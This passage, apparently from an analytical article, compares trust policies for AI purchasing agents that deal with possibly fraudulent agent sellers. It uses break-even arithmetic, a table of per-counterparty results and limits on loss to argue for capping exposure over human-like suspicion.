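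The system also blocks honest trade. In the Ethereum-based network of 1,055 agents, the researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 each. Thirteen could go ahead under the tightest limits on the number and length of trust chains, and 50 could under the loosest. Another 44 could not have gone ahead under any limits, because the network didn't contain enough trust between buyer and seller. In an artificial network of 8,192 well-connected agents, every payment went through under the loosest limits. The system may therefore suit a mature market better than a new one, although new markets need it most.

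This means a lower honest pass rate, h, in the break-even rule. With 20% attackers and a loss limit of $10, reducing h from 95% to 50% lowers the tolerable forgery rate from 38% to 20%.

### Four designs under the same numbers

We can also use the rule to roughly compare high trust with human-like caution. Suppose that 10% of attackers can forge the signal, with h = 0.95, G = 1 and L = 100 as before, and compare four agents. The first ignores the signal and trusts everyone. The second fully trusts verified partners, and the third does too but limits its loss to $10. The fourth also requires a valid signal, but then judges the partner as people do. In Bond and DePaulo's analysis of lie detection, people believed 61% of truths and 53% of lies, so this agent accepts 58% of honest partners and 5.3% of attackers.

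| Design | Average result per counterparty, 2% attackers | Average result per counterparty, 20% attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | −$1.02 | −$19.20 |
| Trust verified partners fully | +$0.73 | −$1.24 |
| Trust verified partners within a $10 loss limit | +$0.91 | +$0.56 |
| Human-like caution | +$0.46 | −$0.60 |

The loss-limited agent does best in both markets and is the only one to make money when attackers are common. However, the table leaves out any honest trade lost to the limit. If the limit reduced the value of each honest deal by more than about 19%, fully trusting verified partners would do better in the market with 2% attackers. With 20% attackers, the loss-limited agent would stay profitable until honest deals had lost about three-quarters of their value.

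Verification helps only if the signal is hard to forge. If every attacker could forge it, the agent that fully trusts verified partners would lose $1.07 per counterparty in the safer market. That is slightly more than the agent that trusts everyone would lose, because verification would stop no attackers and still turn away 5% of honest partners.

The figures for human-like caution are the least certain because they are based on applying lie-detection rates to the choice of business partners. The calculation also assumes that a forged certificate doesn't make an attacker more believable, which favors the cautious agent.

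### The best case for each side

High trust in verified partners works best when attackers are rare and forgery is difficult. With 2% attackers, the second agent makes about 36 more honest deals per 100 counterparties than the human-like one and suffers about one more successful attack per 1,000. It also doesn't have to pay for a second opinion on every deal. Over the longer term, sending a seller more business may also give it more reason to stay honest if its future fees are worth more than it could steal by cheating, as in the β = 0.95 case.

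The case for caution is strongest where losses can't be capped. The purchasing agent can limit a payment to $10, but once it has sent a complete file of customer records, it can't limit the damage from a leak. It could send a few sample records first, though a patient cheat would handle those perfectly. If 20% of the sellers seeking such files were attackers, full trust would be worthwhile only if the forgery rate were below 3.8%, and a company that can't show its signals are that reliable should refuse or ask a person. Refusing loses at most one honest deal at a time, whereas a new forgery could be used against every copy of the agent at once.

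This is a stronger reason to limit what the agent does than to make it as skeptical as a person. If 20% of partners are attackers and there is no loss limit, adding human-like judgment to the signal is the best choice only when the forgery rate is between about 3.2% and 4.4%. Below that range, the added judgment turns away too many honest partners, and above it, the agent does better by refusing everyone. If 2% are attackers, the range is about 39% to 54%. Suspicion would be worthwhile over a wider range if the agent could recognize lies much better than people do, but copying human caution would not give it that ability.
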